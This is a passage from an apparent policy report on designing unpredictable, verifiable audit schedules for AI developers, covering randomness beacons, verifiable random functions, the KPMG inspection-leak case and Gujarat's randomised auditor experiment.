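Halts also happen by accident. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, describes how a drand test network with 12 nodes and a threshold of seven stopped for about 45 minutes. Two nodes had failed to complete the key setup, another hadn't upgraded its software, and a new employee at a fourth operator had overwritten its key. An update then stopped some of the remaining eight nodes from connecting properly, and the network fell below its threshold.

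A short halt does little harm if the audit rule specifies a round by its number. The key already determines that round's value, so the parties can wait for the network to catch up, and nobody gets a second draw. The rule also needs a fallback in case the network shuts down permanently. The 21-node network was due to close, and the League had voted to cut it to 14 nodes with a threshold of eight in the meantime.

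### How independent the operators are

A threshold of 11 gives little protection against collusion if one person controls 11 nodes. drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes the League as 15 independent organisations, but the number of nodes has changed several times, and some organisations run more than one node. drand's status page lists three nodes under Protocol Labs' name, the company where drand's developers used to work. When those developers left to form Randamu, drand announced that the new company would maintain Protocol Labs' nodes. If one company controlled three of the 21 nodes, it would need only eight other organisations to reach the threshold, or five in the 14-node version.

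Shared software is probably a bigger worry. McClurg (2025) reports in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* that a version released in June 2024 let one operator issue key-setup commands on behalf of the others. Without help from other operators, a rogue operator could have removed the other nodes one by one, lowered the threshold until its own nodes were enough, and recovered the whole key. A member of the League found the bug in February 2025 while writing his own version of drand in another programming language, and the maintainers issued a fix the next day.

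McClurg is confident that nobody used the bug on any major network, because the attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious". That is plausible, since removing members from a group of well-known organisations would be hard to miss, but the assurance comes from the people who wrote the faulty code. The League regularly gives its operators new shares, which makes old ones useless, but the joint key stays the same, so anyone who had stolen it could go on computing future values. The best protection is for operators to run independently written software, and the bug came to light only because one operator was writing its own.

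The League is stronger in its geographic spread. League of Entropy (2020) lists founders including the American company Cloudflare, a Swiss technical university and the University of Chile. In July 2025 Randamu announced that universities in Spain and China had joined. No one government could easily compel 11 operators in so many countries, which would matter for audits under an agreement between the United States and China. The members' funding is less varied. According to Karma, a site that tracks grants, a programme of the Filecoin cryptocurrency network supports drand's upkeep, and Filecoin relies on drand to choose who adds each block. The funder therefore has a reason to want honest values, but drand's future also depends partly on Filecoin's.

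Before relying on the service, an auditor should count owners, software versions and governments separately, and ask which operators sell services to the developer.

### Random numbers from photons

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, takes its randomness from an experiment at NIST, described in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024). A laser produces pairs of entangled photons, and optical fibres carry the two photons in each pair to separate stations about 110 metres apart. Each station picks one of two measurement settings at random and records its result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could arrive from the other. Over millions of pairs, the results match in a pattern that no plan made in advance could produce. Unless signals can travel faster than light, nobody could have known the results beforehand.

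One run takes about a minute and covers 15 million trials. NIST publishes a hash of the raw data, and the university then commits to using the next value from drand to turn that data into 512 unbiased bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded. The experiment ran for only about 17 hours a day because its detectors need extreme cold and the cooling equipment has to warm up and restart.

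The physics rules out one kind of cheating, but users still have to trust that NIST's recording equipment is secure and that the published data came from the experiment. NIST commits to its data before the drand value appears, so someone at NIST or the university would also need drand's future values to foresee or steer the output. But this dependence on drand makes CURBy a poor source to combine with drand, because a failure at drand affects both.

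*Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) proposes to avoid the need for distant stations by running a beacon on a single quantum device that users wouldn't have to trust. Either kind of beacon is more than the parties need for choosing audit dates. They are worried about a dishonest operator, and a well-made ordinary generator is already unpredictable to everyone except its operator.

### Block hashes

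The parties could instead name a future Bitcoin block and use its hash. Bitcoin's miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. A miner can't choose the hash, but it can throw away a winning block whose hash it dislikes.

Suppose a draw has a 10% chance of triggering an inspection, and the developer has bribed miners who control a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power. The miners can discard a block that would trigger an inspection only if they found it, so the chance of an inspection falls to about 7.7%. Each discarded block costs them 3.125 bitcoins plus fees. This attack is much weaker than revealing last in the three-party draw, which cut the chance from 10% to 1% at no cost.

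*Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) goes further and passes the block's header through a delay function, so that a miner must publish the block before knowing whether the result is favourable. It also recommends hashing the entire header, because the field that miners vary to solve the puzzle shows visible patterns.

A block hash is far less safe on a network without mining. Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, and the validator producing a block can now rearrange its transactions and compute a new hash in a moment, as often as it likes. Ferreira and colleagues recognise that a block producer might manipulate the hash in their lottery and suggest combining the hashes of several consecutive blocks. But the producer of the last block already knows the other hashes, so it can still search for a result it likes.

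### Dice in public

Some American states choose which ballots to recount in an election audit by throwing dice. In Colorado, which has done this statewide since 2017, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have a seed of 20 digits. Counties have to submit their lists of ballots before the rolling starts. A published program, which anyone can run, then hashes the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on to pick ballots from the lists.

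Dice require no trust in cryptography, and a sceptical legislator can immediately understand how they work. But if the dice are thrown one at a time, someone who could control the last one would have ten seeds to choose from, which could reduce a 10% chance of an inspection to one in ten billion. The parties can prevent this by shaking all the dice together in a closed box, using dice that none of them supplied. Meeting to do this is practical once a year or once a quarter, but hardly practical every day.

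| Source | Who could foresee a value | Who could steer it | Who could stop it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | NIST | NIST | NIST | Available online in February 2025, with its technical standard still a draft |
| drand | Operators at or above the threshold | Nobody, once the key exists | Enough absent operators | No downtime in the 90 days to 28 February 2026; upkeep planned to the end of the year |
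| CURBy | NIST or the university, with enough drand operators | The same | NIST, the university or drand | Public since 2024; NIST describes daily broadcasts |
| Bitcoin block hash | The winning miner, moments before | Miners willing to discard blocks | Almost nobody | Running |
| Public dice | Nobody | A skilled thrower, or whoever supplies loaded dice | Anyone who can prevent the meeting | Established practice in Colorado |

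The use of dice in real audits is better documented than the use of beacons. NIST's beacon project began partly because the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that public randomness would help in auditing voting machines. NIST now suggests using a beacon to select officials for financial audits, so that auditors can't bias the selection and officials can't know it in advance, but it gives this only as an example and names no agency that has done it. The University of Chile would be a natural place for a first case because it helped to found the League of Entropy, but helping to run a beacon isn't evidence that anyone has used it to select an audit. Brazil's audit lotteries show that governments will accept a public draw, though they don't test beacons.

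### Adding the parties' own numbers

The parties can use both a beacon and their own draw. They can commit to their numbers as before, reveal them by noon, and combine them with a value that drand publishes at one o'clock. The beacon value has to come after the reveals, because if it came out at eleven, the last party to reveal could again choose between two seeds.

The table shows what a developer could gain in a draw that has a 10% chance of inspection and uses the network of 21 nodes, each with a separate operator. The figures apply if the parties fixed the rule in advance and leave out any number that its owner withholds.

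| Who colludes with the developer | Beacon alone | Beacon plus the three parties' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No gain | No gain |
| Auditor and regulator | No gain | No gain |
| 11 beacon operators | Knows every result in advance | Can cut the chance to 1% by revealing last |
| 11 operators and the auditor | Knows every result in advance | Can cut the chance to 0.01% |
| 11 operators, the auditor and the regulator | Knows every result in advance | Can choose the result |

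The second row shows the main gain over a private draw, in which all three parties could collude to pick any seed and present it to the public as random. With the beacon added, they would also need 11 operators to collude. Mell and colleagues get similar protection from a block hash. Their design for several providers of random numbers withstands collusion among all the providers, or between many miners and all but one of the providers.

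Conversely, the parties' own numbers protect them against a corrupt beacon. Even if eleven operators know drand's value for next March, they can't work out the seed as long as the regulator keeps its number secret. They can only help whoever reveals last, and the parties can prevent that with the same remedies they would use in a private draw.

The parties could also add a second beacon, as long as neither operator can see the other's value before fixing its own. NIST's format supports this because each pulse contains a commitment to the randomness in the next one. An operator that foresees an unwelcome result could still claim a fault and skip a pulse, and Mell and colleagues note that only concern for its reputation discourages this.

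Not every draw needs this extra work. For a yearly sample of committed records, rolling dice at an open meeting is probably enough. Draws made every morning need to be automated, and for those, drand combined with the parties' own numbers looks like the best choice available, provided someone checks from time to time who is running the nodes.

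## Keeping the schedule secret before a visit and provable after it

If the seed and the rule for generating dates from it are public, anyone can check the year's inspection dates, but the developer can also work them out in advance. If only the auditor knows the seed, she can still leak the dates, and nobody else can tell whether she is following the schedule until she reveals the seed.

This conflict hardly matters for checks of committed records, which the developer can no longer change, but it matters for visits, which depend on surprise. There are at least four ways to handle it.

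### A fresh public draw each morning

The simplest method is to have no schedule. At six each morning, the parties take a new value from a public randomness beacon and hash it with the date and the developer's name. Inspectors set out if the result falls in the lowest 4% of possible values, which happens about 15 times a year. Nobody can leak a result in advance unless enough beacon operators collude to compute it early. Outsiders can check every result as soon as it appears.

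The drawback is that the developer sees the result when the inspectors do. If they need four hours to reach the site, the developer has that long to prepare. On the 96% of mornings when no visit is drawn, it learns that nobody is coming that day, so it can safely switch off its monitoring for an afternoon on about 350 days a year. Hourly draws would shorten the safe period to an hour plus travel time, but inspectors would have to be on call day and night.

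Morning draws therefore work best against violations that last for days, at sites close to the inspectors.

### A random function that only the auditor can compute

A verifiable random function lets the auditor learn the result before the developer does and prove afterwards that she didn't choose it. It is a function with a secret key. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, and the key's holder can prove that she computed it correctly. An auditor could use one as follows:

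1. In December, she creates a secret key and a matching public key, and registers the public key where everyone can see it.
2. Each morning, her computer joins the day's beacon value to the date and the developer's name, and applies the function with her secret key.
3. It scales the output to a number from 0 to 9,999. She visits if the number is below 400, which gives a 4% chance.
4. The next day, she publishes the output and its proof, whether or not she made a visit.

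Suppose the number is 7,316 for 3 March and 212 for 4 March, so she stays at home on the first day and visits on the second. The developer knows the beacon value, the rule and her public key, but without her secret key it can only assume a 4% chance of a visit on each day. On 5 March she publishes the proof for 4 March, and anyone can confirm that her key gives 212 for that day.

She also has to publish proofs for days without a visit. Otherwise she could skip a visit as a favor to the developer, and nobody would know that one had been due.

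*RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, specifies two versions of the function. This example shows roughly how the elliptic-curve version works, using ordinary numbers in place of points on a curve. Everyone knows a base number, 5. The auditor's secret key is 13, and her public key is 5 × 13 = 65. A public hash function turns the day's input into 7. She multiplies 7 by her secret key to get 91, and the hash of 91 is the day's output.

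She now has to show that she multiplied 7 by the same secret that went into her public key, without revealing the secret. She picks a random number that she will use only once, say 4, and computes 4 × 5 = 20 and 4 × 7 = 28. She hashes 65, 7, 91, 20 and 28 together and gets, say, 3. Then she computes 4 + 3 × 13 = 43. The proof consists of 91, 3 and 43.

Anyone can check it by computing 43 × 5 − 3 × 65 = 20 and 43 × 7 − 3 × 91 = 28, then confirming that the same five numbers hash to 3. If she had multiplied 7 by anything other than 13, the hash would almost certainly not match. As in drand's scheme, the elliptic curve stops anyone from dividing 65 by 5 to find her key.

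Two properties make the function suitable for audits. The first, which Goldberg and colleagues call uniqueness, is that the auditor can't find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same input, so she can't pick whichever output suits her. The second is that a proof for one input doesn't make the output for any other input predictable, so yesterday's proof doesn't help the developer predict tomorrow's output. This second property goes back to *Verifiable random functions*, in which Micali, Rabin and Vadhan introduced these functions in 1999.

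The auditor must register her key before the beacon values exist. Otherwise, she could cheat by trying thousands of keys and keeping one that produces a convenient schedule.

She could also build a defective key on purpose. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues, in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, found that nearly all the designs they examined allow this in some form. In one attack, she builds every part of the key from powers of a single number. For 256-bit inputs, the function then has only about 33,000 possible outputs instead of an astronomical number, so she can guess results far too often. For one design, the researchers give evidence that no efficient test could reliably spot such a key.

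The designs they examined avoid relying on an idealised hash function. Designs that do rely on one, such as the elliptic-curve version in *RFC 9381*, do not have this problem. Its outputs stay unpredictable even if a cheat made the key, provided the checking software validates the key and the input is unpredictable, as a future beacon value is. The specification forbids the other version, which is based on the older RSA cryptosystem, wherever the maker of the key might cheat.

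The auditor could still give the developer her secret key. The developer could then work out each decision as soon as the beacon value appeared, for as long as she used that key. She should keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that releases one day's result at a time, and replace the key regularly.

The parties can also choose how early she learns the result. If Monday's decision uses the previous Monday's beacon value, she has a week to assemble a team, but she or anyone with access to the device also has a week to warn the developer. A gap of a day or two seems a reasonable compromise for a site within easy reach.

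### A secret seed combined with a later public value

The auditor doesn't need a special function if she is willing to wait for the proof. In December she draws a secret seed and publishes a commitment to it. On 2 January a beacon publishes a value, which the parties had agreed in advance to use. She hashes that value with her secret seed to get the seed for the whole year's schedule. When the year is over, she reveals her secret seed, and anyone can recompute the dates.

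This is better than having the auditor draw 4217 alone, because she can't keep redrawing until she gets a convenient month. She commits to her number before she knows the beacon value it will be combined with. The developer knows the beacon value but not her number, so it can't work out the schedule.

But she knows every date from 2 January, so she could leak the whole year's schedule in one conversation. Outsiders also have to wait until the following January to check anything, since revealing the seed in June would expose the visits in July. She can shorten the wait with a chain of daily numbers, like the one Mell and colleagues describe, where each number is the hash of the next day's. She can then publish each number after its day has passed without exposing later ones, but she still knows the whole year's dates and could leak them just as easily.

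Losing the seed is also a problem, because an auditor who dislikes the schedule could report a failed disk to get a second draw. The parties should require her to deposit a backup in December, split among outside holders, and penalize her if she can't prove the dates at the end of the year. The verifiable random function is less open to this trick when it uses a new beacon value each day, because nobody knows what a replacement key will produce from values that don't exist yet.

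### A sealed schedule that custodians open together

In the last two designs, a corrupt auditor can see ahead. Custodians can prevent this by holding the schedule in encrypted form and opening it one day at a time:

1. Five custodians, perhaps a court, two universities, an accounting body and a foreign regulator, create a joint key in the way that drand's operators do. Any three of them can use it.
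2. In December, the developer, the auditor and the regulator each draw 365 random numbers, one for each day. Each party encrypts its numbers separately to the custodians' key. It first posts a hash of the encrypted list and then the list itself, so that nobody can adapt its numbers to another party's.
3. The evening before each day, at least three custodians send the auditor their parts of the decryption for that day's three numbers. She combines the numbers by XOR and visits if the result falls in the lowest 4% of the range.
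4. After the day has passed, she publishes the numbers with proof that they match the encrypted lists.

No one draws up the calendar, so no one has a copy to leak. The custodians can open a party's numbers without that party's help, which also prevents the last-revealer attack. In a simpler version, the auditor would write and encrypt the calendar, but she would then know every date.

The main danger is that three custodians together can open the whole year's numbers in December without leaving a trace. If three are absent on a given day, the auditor can't open that day's numbers. The custodians also have to respond every day of the year, which is a lot to ask of a court.

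| Design | Who can foresee a visit | Who could steer the dates | What outsiders can check | Time to prepare | If someone loses a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning draw | Nobody until the draw, then everyone | Whoever can steer the public source | Every result, at once | Hours, and the developer gets the same | The auditor holds no key |
| Verifiable random function | Anyone with the auditor's key, as far ahead as the chosen gap | The auditor, if she knows beacon values before registering her key | Each day's result, from the next day | As long as the gap | Use morning draws until she registers a new key |
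| Committed seed plus public value | Anyone with the seed, for the whole year | The auditor, if she knows the beacon value before committing | Nothing until the year ends, unless she uses a chain | Up to a year | Rebuild the seed from a backup, never redraw |
| Custodians | The auditor, from the evening before; any three custodians, for the whole year | All three parties together; or one that commits last, with three custodians who have seen the others' lists | Each day's result, from the next day | Overnight, or longer if the custodians open it earlier | The process survives two lost shares but not three |

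A verifiable random function is probably the best default for site visits. It needs one honest key holder and little daily work, and it doesn't reveal to the developer which days are safe. Custodians are worth the trouble when the auditor is the party most likely to leak, for instance because the developer pays the auditor. These precautions assume that people who know about upcoming inspections will sometimes be tempted to leak them, as has happened in accounting.

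### The KPMG case

The PCAOB, the American regulator of auditors, inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits every year. It keeps the selection secret until shortly before an inspection so that the firm can't improve its files in advance. In 2013, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected.

As one step toward improving its inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB. KPMG admitted the facts in the order. On his last day at the PCAOB in 2015, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. Within days of his arrival at KPMG, senior partners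 asked him for the list.

The 2015 list was of little use to KPMG's partners. Accounting firms have a short period after issuing an audit report to assemble the supporting papers, and then they lock the file. By the time the partners saw the list, the firm had locked the papers for all but two of the audits, and nobody appears to have changed any. But the partners sent Sweet to tell some audit teams why the PCAOB had selected them, so that the teams could prepare their answers.

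The next leak, in March 2016, came at a worse time because KPMG could still revise its audit files. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspection leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients on that year's inspection list. The firm had issued its audit reports on all 13 but was still within the 45 days allowed for assembling the files. Its staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and proposed revisions. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that the work was a routine follow-up covering 35 banks.

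That year the inspectors had no criticism of how KPMG audited banks' general reserves for bad loans, an area where they had often found fault. They cited two of the reworked audits as examples of good quality. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks' audits as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six. The two groups weren't matched, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if the seven reworked audits had each had a 60% chance of a deficiency, all seven would have passed about one time in 600.

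Wada passed on another list in February 2017. He texted Holder, "I have the grocery list," and then gave her the full selection for the year, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more. But when Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list, the partner suspected a leak and reported it, and the firm told the regulator.

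KPMG's $50 million penalty covered both its illicit use of PCAOB data and a separate scandal in which its auditors shared answers to training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019).

### How the convictions fell apart

Prosecutors charged six people. Four pleaded guilty, and in March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and prosecutors argued that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property. The jury acquitted both men of conspiracy to defraud the United States, a charge that didn't depend on property.

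While they were appealing, another case changed the law. The Second Circuit's *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022) concerned a leak of a federal health agency's plans for new payment rates. By then, the Justice Department's position was that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency itself. The appeals court accepted this and sent the main charges back for dismissal.

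In July 2023, prosecutors applied the same reasoning to the KPMG case. In a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the Second Circuit, they conceded that the inspection lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power" and asked to drop the case against both men. Courts then vacated the other four convictions. The last was Holder's, in March 2024, after she had served her eight-month sentence. She had also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the SEC, a charge the ruling on property didn't affect. Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that the judge vacated that conviction too, because he didn't want to leave her worse off than her co-defendants.

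The professional penalties lasted longer. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that the SEC barred all six from practising before it, and that most lost or gave up their accounting licences.

### Limiting what one person can leak

The 2015 and 2016 leaks involved the same firm and regulator, and differed mainly in whether KPMG could still edit its files. KPMG now locks its papers within two business days of issuing a report. An AI developer that commits to its logs within minutes would have even less time to alter them, although its staff could still rehearse their answers. Early commitment therefore protects checks of records better than keeping the list secret does.

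Visits do need secrecy, which the PCAOB's access rules failed to protect. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018), written before trial, alleges that Wada opened the KPMG list after he had stopped working on KPMG. The database warned users that misuse could bring criminal penalties but did not block his access. An audit body should show each person only the visits they are about to carry out, remove access when they change teams, and have someone outside the team review the access log.

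It should also stop anyone negotiating a job with a developer from seeing that developer's schedule. Holder was seeking a job at KPMG when she first sent Sweet confidential material, and she disclosed the job search to the PCAOB's ethics staff about two weeks later. Wada sent Holder his résumé between the two lists he leaked in 2017. AI auditors and developers recruit people with much the same skills, so such job negotiations will probably be common.

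How much a single leak reveals also matters. Wada was able to reveal 47 inspections in one call in February 2017 because the PCAOB had a list for the whole year. If an auditor learns each decision two days ahead, a similar call can reveal at most two days of the schedule, unless she hands over the key itself.

KPMG also hired a consultant to predict the 2016 selections, and Sweet helped by explaining the regulator's confidential criteria. When experts choose targets by judgement, knowing their criteria is nearly as useful as having the list. A random draw with published weights avoids this problem because it has no secret criteria.

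Better controls might not have exposed the scheme sooner, since it ran for almost two years and came to light because one partner spoke up. Afterward, the PCAOB strengthened its data security and set up an internal ethics tip line. Another option is to pay insiders to report leaks.

### Writing an offence of disclosure

A legislature that wants to deter leaks of AI audit schedules shouldn't rely on fraud law, because it may protect private auditors no better than it protected the PCAOB. According to the lawyers Kolansky and Dickson, the Second Circuit held in a 2025 case about an employee of an online marketplace that a company's confidential information isn't property under the wire fraud statute if it has no commercial value to the company. An audit firm could argue that its schedule has commercial value because clients pay for surprise audits, but relying on that argument would be risky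 for a prosecutor.

A better offence would cover the disclosure itself, whatever the information is worth. It could apply to anyone who knowingly gives a developer non-public information about whether, when or where an audit will take place, and to anyone who uses such information knowing that it is secret. Several details of the KPMG case suggest what else to include:

- Former staff, contractors, custodians and data-centre operators, as well as current employees of the auditor. Sweet shared the 2015 list after he had left the regulator.
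- Keys, selection criteria and areas of focus, as well as dates.
- News that no visit is coming. In August 2015, according to the SEC's allegations, Sweet told a colleague that four clients were "NOT on the PCAOB's planning radar".

The offence needs exceptions for publishing the schedule once a visit is over and for reporting wrongdoing to the regulator. Otherwise an auditor could threaten an employee who exposes a leak with prosecution. Contracts and licensing rules should carry their own penalties, because in the KPMG case such penalties largely remained in place after the convictions were overturned.

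### Leaks without a list

A developer can predict a visit without seeing the schedule. Suppose inspectors book hotel rooms near a data centre before 90% of their visits, and someone from the audit firm books a room there for other reasons before 2% of days without a visit. If a hotel receptionist tells the developer about a booking, the chance of a visit the next day rises from 4% to 65%. If the receptionist reports no booking, it falls to about 0.4%. A developer planning to cheat would find reports of no booking more useful, because it would get them on most days.

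The remedy is to make the same preparations whether or not a visit is due. The audit firm can rent a flat near each main site for the year, or station inspectors there permanently. It can also have one team cover several developers and tell the inspectors their destination only when they set off. If each of six developers has a 4% chance of a visit on any given day, the team goes out on about 22% of days, and a developer that sees it leave can infer only an 18% chance of being visited. But if the developers see the team stay in the office, all six know they won't be visited that day, so the team should sometimes go out without visiting anyone.

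Access requests are harder to hide, because a data centre may want visitors' names a day ahead. The audit contract can require each site to clear a standing list of inspectors at the start of the year and to admit any of them on arrival. If the site needs to train visitors or check their equipment, it should do so for everyone on the list at the same time.

Small staffing changes can also reveal an upcoming visit, such as when an inspector cancels her other meetings or the only specialist in chip logs turns on an out-of-office message. A fixed rota that keeps a full team free every day prevents this, though the audit firm has to pay people to wait. An operator who watches network traffic can infer a visit even from encrypted messages if the custodians exchange them only before visits, or if the auditor looks up a site's floor plan the night before. Custodians should therefore send messages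 of the same length at the same hour every day, and the auditor should download all the floor plans in January.

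## Assigning and paying the auditors

Even when an inspection is a complete surprise, the inspector has a reason to write a mild report if the developer chose her firm, pays its fee and decides each year whether to hire it again. She can do so without lying, by calling a deviation immaterial or accepting an explanation without checking it.

AI evaluators already feel this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The best evidence on how much such pressure distorts audits, and how to reduce it, comes from factories in India.

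### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

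*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment from 2009 on all 473 plants in two regions that qualified for audits. A random 233 of them moved to a new system, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

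- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Pay.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- **Backchecks.** A backcheck is a second, independent check of a sample of an auditor's findings. Staff from engineering colleges came unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
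- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay also depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let them check both groups of auditors against an independent measurement.

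### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% were above it.

This bunching was suspicious but didn't prove fraud. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. Either way, an independent team would have found the same bunching. But in the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because an auditor who takes no measurements writes down a safe figure for clean and dirty plants alike.

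An AI regulator could look for test scores that bunch just below the level at which a developer's own framework treats a model as dangerous. Because there are so few developers, it would have to collect individual test results over several years to see any pattern, and it would still need someone to repeat a sample of the tests.

### How much the new system changed

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the change.

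Under Gujarat's old system, backchecks found about 44% of readings above the limit, but auditors put only about 16% above it, so they reported roughly one violation in three. Under the new system they reported about six in seven. In the earlier example of 13 random visits a year, an auditor who reports every violation she finds has a 51% chance of exposing a 19-day violation. At the old reporting rate her chance would be about 22%, which an honest auditor could match with four or five visits, and at the new rate it would be about 46%.

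About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

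Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only when it risked a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit.

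Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, and only the backchecks were a surprise. The experiment therefore can't show what random audit dates would have added. But it does show that auditors can become much more honest without them, so a regulator that can make only one reform should probably change who picks and pays the auditor rather than the audit dates.

### Which part made the difference

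The first three parts began together, and the experiment was too small to test them separately. The bonuses came a year later. When they began, auditors' pollution readings at the plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while readings at the other plants stayed flat. The bonuses probably caused the rise, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain it.

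The evidence for backchecks is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently been backchecked became more accurate in their audits of plants under the old system, where they previously had no reason to expect a backcheck.

Duflo and colleagues argue that backchecks, assignment of auditors and adequate fees depend on one another. If nobody checks an auditor's work, she can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, those known for leniency will keep winning customers even when backchecks occur. An assigned auditor will skimp on the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost. This argument is persuasive, and it suggests that a central pool for AI audits would do little if developers still chose which auditors the pool paid.

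The results may not fully carry over to AI audits. The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could fade if backcheckers began to collude with auditors. Smoke measurements are also easier for a second team to repeat than judgements about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety framework.

### Independence rules in Illinois and California

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's results, and the report must list any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a different firm the year after a bad one.

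California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules. According to Mondaq's guide, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. The law also bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the developer during the audit. CalMatters' record of the bill shows that an earlier version extended this ban to 12 months after the audit. The enacted law lets an auditor apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, and the KPMG case shows how much a hoped-for job can influence someone. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the independence rules because their own board regulates them.

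The Illinois Act does not provide for outside assignment, rotation or backchecks, and Mondaq's guide lists none of these for California. Gujarat's court had also set safeguards against conflicts of interest, but auditors there still depended on the plants for the next year's work.

### Drawing from a small pool

As of December 2026, there is no official count of qualified AI auditors. Illinois doesn't license them, and California's register hasn't opened. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects the Illinois requirements to significantly limit the pool of qualified auditors in the short term.

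*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) describes two main groups of candidate auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but have yet to build knowledge of advanced models into their methods. Specialised evaluation labs have that knowledge, but they test models instead of auditing compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The article's claim that the Illinois law forbids such relationships seems too strong. The Act forbids only a "financial interest" and doesn't define the term, so an unpaid research partnership may be allowed. Both authors have senior roles at an AI assurance company, which stands to gain from demand for new auditors.

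No official record shows these organisations' size or income from developers either. The verification organisations that California designates will have to report the funding sources that bear on their independence, but their first reports aren't due until at least a year after designation, which probably means 2028.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, but AI may have only a handful. If five firms could audit a given developer and two had disqualifying ties to it, the draw would be among three, and the developer could study the methods of all three in advance. Random assignment from so few firms produces little surprise, but it still prevents a lenient firm from earning its next contract by pleasing the developer, even if only two firms are eligible.

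The regulator can also randomly draw an accounting firm and an evaluation lab separately and have them work as a pair. Three accounting firms and four labs make 12 possible pairs, each with both kinds of expertise. If the developer has one friend in each group, the chance of drawing both friends is one in 12, and in most other cases at least one member of the pair has no reason to keep quiet.

Firms also differ in how much work they can take on. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to each firm in proportion to its number of certified teams. An AI regulator could do the same, though teams from the same firm aren't independent of one another, because they share an employer.

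### Vetoes, conflict lists and rotation

Developers will want a right to reject auditors, sometimes for good reason, such as when an auditor also works for a competitor. But they could also use this right to reject auditors until the random draw picks one they prefer.

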